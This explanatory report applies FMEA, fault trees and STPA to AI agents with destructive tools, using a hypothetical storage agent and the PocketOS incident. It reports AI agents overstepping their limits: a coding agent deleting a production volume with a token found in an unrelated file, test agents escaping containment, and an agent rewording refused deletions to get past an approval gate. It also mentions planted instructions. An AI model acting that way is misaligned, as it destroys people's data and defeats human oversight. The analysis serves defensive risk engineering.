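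In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the RPN with *action priority* tables. The team still gives three ratings, but looks up their combination in a table instead of multiplying them. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, explain that the tables give most weight to severity and least to detection. The resulting priority is High, Medium or Low, meaning that the team must, should or could act. For severities of 9 and 10, the AIAG and VDA handbook recommends that management review any High or Medium result. SAE International's FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021), also introduced action priority.

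The tables remove the arithmetic and its false precision. They also make each failure mode's priority depend only on its own ratings. If a team instead acts on the top quarter of its RPNs, adding a few minor entries may change which major ones qualify. Rangel and colleagues saw this happen as their list went from 46 failure modes to 37 and then 63.

Their study compared the two methods on those 63 failure modes, which nine physicists from different Ontario cancer centres had rated. The main comparison used each failure mode's lowest occurrence rating, highest severity rating and average detection rating. The traditional method selected the 30 failure modes that had an RPN in the top quarter or a severity of at least 8. Action priority selected seven, all of them among the 30, and took less than half the time.

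The paper also suggests that action priority is less sensitive than the traditional method to differences between raters, but its counts indicate the opposite. Action priority selected eight failure modes with average ratings and 38 with the highest rating anyone gave on each scale. The traditional method went only from 24 to 30, partly because it selects the top quarter, which is always about the same size.

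The action priority tables might not flag the misread label either. In the Ontario study, one error involving the wrong version of a treatment plan received a Low action priority despite a severity of 9 and an RPN of 72. The misread label has similarly low ratings for occurrence and detection, so it would probably be Low as well. For an agent that can destroy data permanently, the older rule of examining every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10 is worth keeping alongside the tables. The rule adds some work, since severity alone accounted for 14 of the 30 failure modes that the traditional method selected.

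### Whether different raters agree

Both methods depend on the ratings. *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009) tested how much the ratings depend on who gives them in a British hospital setting, and *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) gives the full scores. Two teams of seven health professionals separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team met four times for 90 minutes.

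The teams had 17 failures in common and gave none of them the same RPN. The totals for these failures were 1,165 and 4,518. The difference matters because the teams also ranked the failures in different orders. If one team had scored every failure four times as high as the other, the order would have been the same. One team gave 96 to failing to find a doctor to write the prescription and 12 to identifying the wrong patient, while the other gave them 80 and 168. The teams' ratings differed significantly for severity and detection, though not quite for occurrence. Some of the comparisons are rough, since Shebl sometimes had to match one team's entry with two or three of the other's.

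Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' ratings with three years of the hospitals' incident reports and found no significant correlation for severity or occurrence. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. This comparison is weaker evidence than the disagreement between the teams, because only 13 reports matched a failure on the teams' lists and staff do not report every error.

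The results also depend on how a team combines its members' opinions. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had one team score 30 possible chemotherapy errors twice, first by averaging individual scores and then by discussion. Almost three-fifths of the scores differed, and nearly twice as many errors scored above the cutoff for action after discussion.

People from the same profession can agree quite well. Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among three medical physicists on severity was between 0.83 and 0.95 at every stage of a cancer treatment. When three radiation therapists also rated the treatment stage, agreement on detection fell from 0.89 to 0.30. The therapists operate the equipment, so they may well have judged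 differently what somebody would notice. An engineer who built the storage agent's gate and a manager who approves 40 requests a day could disagree in the same way.

Some results are more encouraging. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* compared a group given full FMEA training with one given a short version and found statistically significant differences in only 5 percent of RPNs. The groups may have differed on more of them, because a test can miss real differences when few people give ratings.

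Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* and recommended against using FMEA to rank failures numerically, although they saw value in having a mixed team map the process. That seems right for the storage agent too, because the worksheet would have exposed the approval failure whatever number the team wrote beside it. The company also should not borrow ratings from elsewhere, since the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that scales and scoring methods varied even between studies in a single field.

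### What changes when the part is a language model

An engineer can often look up how frequently a mechanical part fails under stated conditions, but a language model's failure rate depends heavily on what it reads. Suppose the storage agent misreads one label in 10,000 tasks when the names are distinct and one in 50 when they are nearly identical. If 2 percent of its 10,000 yearly tasks involve similar names, the company should expect about five misreadings a year. If 20 percent do, it should expect about 41 from the same model. The worksheet should therefore specify the condition, such as "misreads the label when two names differ by one character", and the team should estimate how often that condition arises.

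A model can also succeed on an input once and fail on it the next time, because models usually choose their output partly at random. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring how often all of several repeated trials succeed. If a task succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, it will pass eight trials in a row only 43 percent of the time. Repetition also distinguishes a model that fails on 1 percent of attempts at every task from one that always fails on 1 percent of tasks. Both have the same average failure rate, but the company could find the tasks that always fail and rename the volumes involved, whereas random failures need a barrier further along the path.

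In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used variation between runs to sort defects in an early-stage agent system for auditing documents. Over 220 runs on synthetic documents, a faulty connection between components produced the same warning every time, while some of its consequences varied greatly from run to run. They then applied FMEA-style severity levels to the warnings, replacing detection with exposure, which is how widely and for how long a failure has effects. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking.

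However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because the faulty connections hid the difference. The storage company might likewise learn little about how often its model misreads labels until it fixes its harness.

A failure can come from the model's context, the text it is given, as well as from a faulty part. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to confirm when the harness shortened a long conversation, as it was designed to do. An analyst who listed only programs would have had no obvious row for that failure. Analysts should also list the standing rules, tool descriptions, volume names, log extracts and conversation summaries, and ask how each could mislead the model.

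Rating occurrence again after a repair also takes care. If the company sees five unwanted deletions in the year before a change and two in the year after, with the same workload, the improvement may be luck. Even if the change did nothing, a split at least that favourable would occur about 23 percent of the time, assuming the deletions are independent. The comparison is even weaker if failures come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving cars being tested in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month, but the fall was no longer distinguishable from zero once they allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts. Cruise's fall of about 7 percent a month was still distinguishable from zero after the same correction.

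### The four-level AI-FMEA

Pan and colleagues adapt the worksheet to AI systems by sorting failures into four levels. The storage examples are hypothetical.

- **Technical component:** the model, its data or its infrastructure gives a wrong result, as when the model misreads a label.
- **Operational loop:** the cycle of reading, deciding and acting goes wrong, as when the harness retries a call that has already succeeded.
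- **Agentic conduct:** the agent's actions exceed its authority, as when it deletes one volume under an approval for another.
- **Network and governance:** the links between agents or the organisation's oversight fail, as when nobody is responsible for checking the backups.

The loop and conduct levels can look alike. At the loop level, the analyst asks whether the agent's checks and stopping rules ran, and at the conduct level, whether the resulting actions stayed within the agent's authority. In the approval example, the gate ran its check, but the action was still unauthorised.

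One incident can involve all four levels. In the cybersecurity tests where agents reached real systems, Pan and colleagues place finding a way out at the component level, continuing beyond the intended test environment at the loop level, the effects on real systems at the conduct level, and weak oversight of the tests at the governance level.

Their table has 12 failure modes. Two bear most directly on unintended execution:

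| Failure mode | Levels | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Loop and conduct | Ambiguous operating procedure; excess permissions; mistaken target; no way to undo the action | Action outside the task's scope; access to credentials; attempted destructive call | Minimal permissions; independent action gate; confirmation; ability to undo |
| Evaluation-containment failure | Conduct and governance | Reduced safeguards; unintended outward connection; overlap between test and real targets | Traffic leaving the test environment; changed privileges; probing of production systems | Checking the target; list of permitted destinations; decoys that raise an alarm; automatic isolation |

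The containment row is a useful addition because a team may assume that nothing serious can happen during a test. If the storage company tests its agent in a copy of the account but leaves a production credential there, a test deletion can destroy real data. The worksheet should therefore cover the test environment as well as the finished system.

The row on unsafe actions is too broad to use as it stands. A mistaken target and excess permissions need different remedies, and the lack of an undo function makes a wrong deletion permanent rather than causing it. The storage company would have to split this row into several, much as its own worksheet does. The table also has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so a team can use it to find failures but not to rank them.

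### One failure at a time

An FMEA row describes one failure and its consequences. Touzet and colleagues note that the method focuses on individual components and functions. This focus makes the work manageable, but it can hide a serious combination of failures. Similarly, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of agents can fail through their interactions even if each agent is safe on its own.

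The rows for the misread label and the stopped backup job show the difficulty. If the team assumes that backups work, it might lower the severity of a misread label from 10 to 5, since engineers could restore the volume. The stopped backup job has a severity of 2 because it harms nobody by itself. Both rows now look tolerable, but if the two failures coincide, the company permanently loses a production database. The team could assume that backups always fail, but then the worksheet would not reflect the benefit of maintaining them. To find such combinations of failures, the team has to start from the permanent loss and work backward, as in a fault tree.

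## Working backward from the unwanted action: fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways one unwanted event can happen. The analyst writes that event at the top and works downward, asking at each step what would be enough to cause the event above. The finished tree shows which failures have to coincide for the unwanted event to happen.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three fault trees: for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. The handbook warns against building a tree by joining FMEA rows, because the rows do not record how failures combine. A finished FMEA worksheet is still a good way to check whether the tree has missed a cause.

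### Top event, gates and cut sets

Analysts call the event at the top of the tree the *top event*. For the storage agent, it is "production volume permanently lost through a deletion nobody wanted". This wording determines what belongs in the tree. If the agent deletes a test volume, or if engineers restore the production volume, the top event has not happened. A company that wants to study those outcomes needs a separate tree for each.

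Gates connect each event to its causes. With an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough. Each branch ends in *basic events*, which the analyst does not break down further, often because she has no data on anything more detailed.

Fault trees for unwanted actions tend to have AND gates, while those for missing actions tend to have OR gates. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a pipe that has two valves. Water fails to arrive if the source is dry or either valve is shut. Unwanted water arrives only if the source supplies it and both valves let it through. The storage agent's gate and credential work like the valves. Each such barrier makes an unwanted deletion harder but gives a wanted deletion another way to fail.

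The analyst should move down the tree in small steps. If she jumps straight from the lost volume to a misread label, she will miss an old cleanup script that deletes volumes without involving the model. Under the handbook's "No Miracles" rule, she should also assume that everything else works normally, so she can't count on a provider outage to block an unwanted deletion.

A *cut set* is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any one event would leave too few to cause the top event. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines both terms using a function π(S), which equals 1 if the events in the set S cause the top event and 0 if they do not. S is a cut set if π(S) = 1, and it is minimal if π equals 0 for every smaller set within S.

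In one example, a computer has two processors and can run on either. The two processors together form a minimal cut set, since both have to fail. But both depend on the same power supply, so the power supply is a minimal cut set by itself. The cut sets show that a single failure can stop the computer, though a diagram of the parts might suggest otherwise.

### The storage agent's tree

The tree below uses illustrative probabilities for each task, except for the gate's miss rate of 0.17, which comes from a published test of a real gate.

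- **Production volume permanently lost through a deletion nobody wanted** (AND)
  - An unwanted deletion takes effect (AND)
    - An unwanted delete request arises (OR)
      - The model picks the wrong target: 0.0008
      - The model follows a planted instruction: 0.0001
      - The request is repeated or stale: 0.0001
    - The credential allows the deletion: 0.1
    - The gate misses the request: 0.17
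  - No usable copy exists: 0.05

The three causes under the OR gate are so rare that their probabilities can simply be added, which gives 0.001. The probabilities under the AND gates multiply:

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.00000085

That is 8.5 losses in 10 million tasks. At 10,000 tasks a year, the company should expect 0.0085 losses a year, or about one every 118 years. It could still lose a volume next week, and 100 companies with the same system would together lose an average of 0.85 volumes a year.

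The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes the other events into account. The 0.17 has to be the share of *unwanted* delete requests that the gate lets through, not the share of all its decisions that are wrong. If one request in 1,000 is unwanted, a gate that approves everything is right 99.9 percent of the time but lets through every unwanted request.

The company can estimate the probability that its backups have failed from how often it checks them. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a standby part that fails at rate λ and is inspected at intervals of T is out of order for about λT/2 of the time, because a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. For a backup job that stops once every ten months and is checked monthly, this gives 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, assuming that older copies are useless as soon as the job stops. Weekly checks would reduce the probability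 to about 0.012 and the expected losses to about one in 500 years.

The tree has three minimal cut sets. Each contains one cause of the request, together with the credential, the gate and the missing copy. The set that starts with a wrong target accounts for 80 percent of the total, a share called its *Fussell-Vesely importance*. The set that starts with planted instructions accounts for 10 percent, so complete protection against them would reduce the expected losses by only that much.

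Another measure, *risk achievement worth*, shows how much the total rises if a given event is certain to happen. For the storage agent, it indicates how much the company relies on each barrier:

| Condition | Expected losses a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| All barriers as estimated | 0.0085 | 118 years |
| Gate misses every unwanted request | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Credential allows every deletion | 0.085 | 12 years |
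| No usable copy ever exists | 0.17 | 6 years |

These results cover only the routes in the tree, and Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Suppose the old cleanup script, which bypasses the gate and has its own powerful credential, wrongly deletes a production volume once every ten years. With a 0.05 chance that no copy exists, the script adds 0.005 losses a year, more than half the total from all other routes.

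### When barriers fail together

Suppose the company stores each volume's backups on the volume itself. A deletion then destroys the copies too, so the probability that no usable copy exists rises from 0.05 to 1. Suppose also that the unwanted requests are ambiguous ones, of which the gate misses 0.81, a rate that also comes from a published test. The result becomes:

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.81 × 1 = 0.000081

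The company should now expect 0.81 losses a year, about 95 times as many as before. The gate's higher miss rate multiplies the losses by almost 5, and the location of the backups multiplies them by 20. Tests of the backup job would not reveal the problem, because the job runs on time and its copies are good until the original data is lost.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause defeats several parts or barriers at once. Here, a single deletion removes both the data and the backup. Ambiguity can have a similar effect, because it makes the model more likely to choose the wrong volume and the gate more likely to miss the error. Suppose 5 percent of tasks are ambiguous but produce half of the unwanted requests. The gate's miss rate would be 0.20 averaged over all tasks but 0.49 for unwanted requests.

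If the analyst knows about a dependence, she should draw it in the tree, as Ruijters and Stoelinga do with the power supply. For dependences she cannot identify, she can make a rough allowance with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all the similar parts together. If there are *n* identical parts and each fails with probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail is about:

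((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

The first term covers separate failures that coincide, and the second covers failures with a common cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three parts that each fail with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, all three parts fail together once in a billion times. If 1 percent of failures have a common cause, all three fail together about once in 100,000 times, or 10,000 times as often.

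Extra copies run into the same limit. Suppose each backup of a volume is unusable with probability 0.05, and β is 0.1:

| Backup copies | All unusable, if independent | All unusable, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0051 |

The probability that all copies are unusable cannot fall below βp, or 0.005, however many copies the company adds. It would do better to keep two copies and make them less alike, for example by storing one with another provider under a separate credential. If that lowered β to 0.02, the probability for two copies would be 0.0034.

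Nuclear engineers can estimate such factors from long records of component failures, but a company with a new agent has no such records. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest trying a deliberately high value and looking more closely only if the result changes much. The model works better for similar parts, such as two backups or two reviewers, than for a gate and a backup, which fail in different ways and at different rates.

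Keeping copies in separate locations does not guarantee that they will fail independently. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. The fund had copies in more than one region, but the deletion affected them all. The fund recovered its data from a backup with a different company.

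### The PocketOS deletion as a tree

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. There are two first-hand accounts, one by the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and one by Abdelwahab at Railway. Crane and Abdelwahab each partly blame the design of the other's setup, so the points they agree on deserve the most trust.

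The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that two credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It searched for a credential and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

That credential was a Railway API token. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) calls it an AWS key, but both first-hand accounts contradict this. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. He claims that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the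 choice obvious.

The two accounts differ on where the backups were stored. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and explains that each backup stores only the data that differs from the volume and other backups. Crane's claim that the backups were in the volume itself is therefore right for the purposes of the fault tree, because deleting the volume also deleted the backups that customers could use. Customers could not restore Railway's off-site copies themselves.

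The tree's top event should be "PocketOS loses access to its current production data", because the loss turned out not to be permanent. Five events sit beneath a single AND gate:

| Event | First-hand evidence | Change that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume and sends the identifier of the production one | Both accounts | None that PocketOS could rely on, since written rules were already in place |
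| The agent finds a working token | Both accounts | Keeping the token out of files the agent could read |
| The token can delete production volumes | Both accounts | A token without access to that volume |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Both accounts | A delay during which the customer can undo the deletion |
| PocketOS has no recent copy that it can restore | Crane; Railway's documentation explains why | A daily copy outside the volume |

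The five events form one minimal cut set, so preventing any of them would have prevented the outcome. Permanent loss would have required a sixth event, the failure of every copy that Railway held, which did not happen. PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent the Saturday serving people whose bookings were missing. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

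The delay would have been the best single change. Crane contacted Railway's management within ten minutes, so the 48 hours that the dashboard allowed would have been enough. A delay also works regardless of the agent's reasoning or which token it found. A narrower token might not have helped, because the limits that Abdelwahab describes for workspace and project tokens restrict *where* a token works. A token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete volumes there. An outside copy would have saved most of the data, but PocketOS would still have had to rebuild its service.

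Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays the deletion of backups. One branch of the fault tree seems to remain. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create asked for help in May 2026 after accidentally replacing a volume. According to the reply on Railway's forum, the delay covers deleted volumes but apparently not ones that a customer has wiped.

The token's scope, the immediate deletion and the lack of an independent recent copy were permanent features of the system, so three of the five events were certain before the agent began its task, and only the agent's conduct was uncertain. If the storage company had the same weaknesses and no gate, each of its three barriers would have a failure probability of 1, and its 0.001 chance of an unwanted request per task would mean ten lost volumes a year.

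PocketOS had two other safeguards, Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules, and Crane notes that both failed at once. The beta-factor model would predict this for a high β, since both safeguards were text that relied on the same AI model to obey it. Adding a third written rule would probably have achieved little.

An analyst could have drawn this tree before the incident. Railway's documentation disclosed the problem with the backups, and a customer, tlonny, had already asked about it on the company's forum, in the thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, after worrying about wiping a production volume by mistake.

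### What a probability of error can mean

The least reliable numbers in the storage agent's tree are the three at the bottom, for the model's errors. Engineers usually estimate how often a part fails per hour of use. If the rate λ is constant, the probability of failure within time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. A language model does not wear out with use, so an hourly rate makes little sense for it. A probability per task is more suitable. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat human errors similarly, assigning a probability to each action.

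However, they add that analysts generally leave inappropriate human actions, as opposed to omissions, out of fault trees because it is hard to limit what a person might do instead of the right thing, or to say how likely each possibility is. An unwanted deletion by an agent is this type of error. Before April 2026, few people would have listed "deletes a volume to fix a credential mismatch" as a basic event, let alone given it a probability.

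The figure of 0.0008 for a wrong target can still be clearly understood as a frequency. It means that if the company ran the same model with the same instructions on many tasks drawn from the same mix, the model would request the wrong deletion in 0.08 percent of them. The company can test this, although a new model or a different mix of tasks could make the estimate useless.

The 0.0001 figure for planted instructions is more doubtful because it depends on what attackers choose to do. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it a thousand times in a day, and can also write it to get past the gate. If the gate missed every request that came from a planted instruction, that route's share of the expected losses would rise from 10 percent to about 40 percent, even if attacks became no more common.

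Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four factors in the calculation could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. The expected interval between losses could then be anywhere from 17 months to about 9,500 years.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that classical methods of calculating risk fit AI poorly because they assume that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. It describes an alternative that places each risk in a broad band and records the assumptions behind that placement. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks to society, which are far more open-ended than the actions of an agent with four tools. The storage company has a better chance of listing its failure modes, but it could still reasonably report "less than one loss in ten years" instead of "one in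 118".

Other analysts use only the tree's structure. They look for minimal cut sets with few events, and for events that could share a cause. In the storage agent's original design, every cut set has four events. Moving the backups onto the volume reduces that to three, and a credential that covers the whole account reduces it to two. The analyst can see that the design is getting worse, and which change is responsible, without using probabilities.

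Without numerical estimates, cut sets of the same size look equally important. The storage agent's three cut sets each contain four events, but one accounts for 80 percent of the expected losses. Comparisons between cut sets are often more reliable than the estimated total. In this tree, the credential, the gate and the backups affect all three sets equally, so errors in those estimates cancel out when the analyst compares the sets.

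NASA's history is a warning against dropping the calculations because the answers are unwelcome. Early in the Apollo programme, the estimated chance of a successful mission was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this estimate discouraged NASA from calculating risks, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. For the storage agent, a sensible compromise is to use the fault tree's structure to choose the barriers, and its numbers to compare designs and decide what to test.

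Neither approach handles repeated attempts well. Standard fault trees cannot contain loops, so the analyst has to treat the gate's decision as a single event, but an agent may read the refusal, reword its request and resubmit it. If it makes three attempts, and the gate has an independent 0.17 chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 0.43. Although no component has become less reliable, the expected interval between losses falls from 118 years to about 47.

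## Examining each command: system-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from feedback loops, which a standard fault tree cannot contain. The analyst lists the commands that people and programs in the system can give and works out when each would cause harm, without having to assume that any part has failed.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned test in which a navy pilot was to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved seems to have known that the weapons software would fire a better-placed missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Nobody wanted this launch, even though the pilot had followed the plan and the software had worked as designed.

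The Mars Polar Lander crashed for a similar reason. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the software mistook the resulting signal from the landing sensors for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, points out that the sensors worked as specified. The software lacked a requirement to keep the engines running until it had a current sign of landing. According to Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, the project's safety assessment relied on methods such as fault trees and a variant of FMEA, and it overlooked the missing requirement.

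### Losses and hazards

The first of the four steps is to agree on the losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The storage company might name lost data, interrupted services and wasted money. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing usually no more than seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system that its designers can control and always want to avoid.

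They also tell analysts to keep words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental" out of the list, because such words hide the condition that makes the state harmful. "Unintended deletion" therefore won't do. The storage company's hazards could be:

- **H-1:** A volume that somebody still needs is missing from the account.
- **H-2:** A volume that somebody still needs has no copy that engineers can restore.
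- **H-3:** Volumes that nobody needs remain in the account.

Under these rules, a credential that can delete production volumes is a possible cause of H-1, not a hazard, because it belongs to one component. The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint. For example, H-1 becomes "every volume that somebody needs must stay in the account". A second constraint is that if a needed volume does go missing, the company must notice and restore it before the copy expires.

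### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst diagrams who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller has some way of choosing commands and a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. A person's process model is what she believes. For the agent, "belief" is shorthand for whatever its training and the text in its context lead it to treat as true. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems trained by trial and error, notes that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation when the controller is a trained neural network.

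Suppose a person approves each deletion at the gate and an engineer can halt the agent:

| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback | Belief behind the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | Delete volume | Cloud account | Volume list, logs, status messages | Nobody needs this volume |
| Approver | Approve | Action gate | The agent's summary of its request | The summary describes the real target |
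| Engineer on duty | Halt | Maintenance agent | Alerts from failing services | The agent is doing damage |

The table shows that the approver's only information comes from the agent whose request she is supposed to check, so if the agent is wrong about the account, she will be too. The gate should fetch the volume's details from the provider and show them to her.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to find the *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context, assuming the worst about everything outside the system. There are four types: a controller may fail to give a command, give one that does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time.

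| Command | Not given | Given when harmful | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete volume | The agent leaves a volume that its owner has released (H-3) | The agent deletes a volume that a live service is using (H-1) | The agent deletes a volume before its final backup has finished (H-2) | Does not apply to a single deletion. In a batch, the agent continues after the engineer has withdrawn the task (H-1) |
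| Approve | The approver ignores a request to delete a released volume (H-3) | The approver accepts a request that names a live volume (H-1) | The approver accepts before the log search has finished (H-1) | An approval stays valid after the volume has come back into use (H-1) |
| Halt | The engineer lets the agent continue to delete needed volumes (H-1) | The engineer stops the agent after a wrong deletion but before it has warned the owner, who misses the chance to restore the data (H-2) | The engineer stops the agent after the deletions have taken effect (H-1) | The engineer lifts the halt before anyone has found the cause (H-1) |

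Using the table, a team can identify the stale approval without an incident to suggest it. The table also shows that halting an agent can do harm, which a team could easily miss because stopping feels like the safe choice.

The context in each entry has to be a fact about the world. "The agent deletes a volume that it wrongly believes to be unused" would be a bad entry, because it names one cause and draws attention away from the others. An entry stays in the table even when a safeguard exists, which avoids the FMEA team's problem of deciding whether to assume that backups work. In STPA, the wrong deletion is listed under H-1 whether or not the backups work, and H-2 covers the backups.

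Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst can still overlook the context that makes a command harmful. For example, she could fill in the "given when harmful" column without thinking of a volume that a service uses once a year.

### Two loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Thomas sorts the explanations into four classes. Applied to the deletion of a volume in use, they are:

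1. The agent has correct information and gives the command anyway.
2. The agent's information is wrong, late or missing.
3. The agent does not give the command, but the provider receives it, perhaps from an old cleanup script.
4. The provider receives no command, but the volume disappears, perhaps because a billing rule removes it.

The first scenario belongs to class 2 and begins with a false picture of the environment. A team builds a new version of its booking service on a volume called *staging-bookings*. After the tests go well, the team sends real customers to the new version without renaming the volume. A week later, the agent looks for leftover test volumes. *List volumes* returns each volume's name, size and age, but not the service that uses it. *Read logs* shows steady activity on *staging-bookings*. Automated tests produce steady activity on other staging volumes, so the agent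 assumes this is test traffic and requests the deletion. Its summary reads "staging volume, test traffic only". The approver accepts it, the gate finds a valid approval, and the provider deletes the customers' bookings.

Unlike the model in the FMEA worksheet's misread-label example, the model here reads the label correctly. A more suspicious model might have asked about the traffic, but the output of *list volumes* didn't show the attached service, which would have settled the matter. Leveson and Thomas treat such a scenario as unfinished until the analyst has explained why the feedback was inadequate. Here, the designers of *list volumes* left out the attached service because names had always been enough. The company can add that field, have the gate block deletion of any volume attached to a running service, and tell teams to rename volumes that go live. The first two changes still help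 when a team forgets to rename a volume.

The second scenario, with illustrative numbers, shows how the halt could come late. At 2 a.m. the agent starts on a list of 60 approved deletions and deletes one volume every 20 seconds. The list mistakenly includes live volumes. A monitoring program tests the company's services every ten minutes, and the engineer on duty needs five minutes to read an alert and halt the agent. In the worst case, 15 minutes pass between the first wrong deletion and the halt, enough time for another 45 deletions. Any requests the harness has already queued may go through even after the agent stops.

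A faster response cannot save the first volume because, by design, the system alerts the engineer only after a service has lost its volume and failed. Even with a test every minute and an engineer who reacts within a minute, the agent still removes up to six more volumes. Summer Yue, by contrast, saw the deletions in her inbox in time but could not stop them.

A 48-hour delay before deletions become final, like the one Railway added, would make the halt useful again for any service that fails quickly. It would not protect a volume that the accounts department opens once a month, because nobody would notice in time that it was missing. The company could detach such a volume first, wait more than a month for complaints, and only then delete it.

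### Turning hazards into rules

A constraint such as "the agent must not delete a volume in use" has no effect until a program enforces it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through this step for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the colleague, even though there is no attacker and each tool works properly.

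Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and ask what each of them values. They reverse each value to get a loss, so privacy becomes a leak of private information, and then derive requirements. Finally, they turn the requirements into two rules precise enough for software to check:

- **Data flow:** no email may contain data that is private to someone other than the recipient.
- **Tool order:** an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

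A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules. It would block some data flows and sequences of calls, require others, allow some without asking the user, and refer doubtful ones to the user. This requires information about which data is private and which tools can send data out. Doshi and colleagues would therefore extend the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to make every tool declare its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far others can trust its output.

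They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Their model contains the tools, the messages and their labels, and it defines a privacy leak as a condition that is either true or false at each step. The Alloy Analyzer then searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed size. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model had no rules, and found none once the rules were added. It also confirmed that the rules still allowed useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants. This check matters because rules that blocked every action would also prevent leaks.

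Such a *bounded* check proves that no sequence within the size limit breaks the rules, which ordinary testing cannot do, but a longer sequence still might. Suppose the storage company keeps only the three most recent backups in its account, and the agent's fourth deletion displaces the backup made before the first deletion. A check limited to three deletions would miss this problem.

The proof also covers only the Alloy model, not the running software. If somebody labels a private event "public", the rules will let it through. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls, so they have not shown how well such rules work in practice.

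The storage company could write both kinds of rule. A tool-order rule might require a completed backup of a volume before the agent deletes it. A data-flow rule might forbid the agent from deleting a volume whose identifier it found only in the text of a log, which would stop some planted instructions. Neither rule would have prevented the deletion of *staging-bookings*, but the first would have left a copy to restore.

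### Late intervention and weakening safeguards

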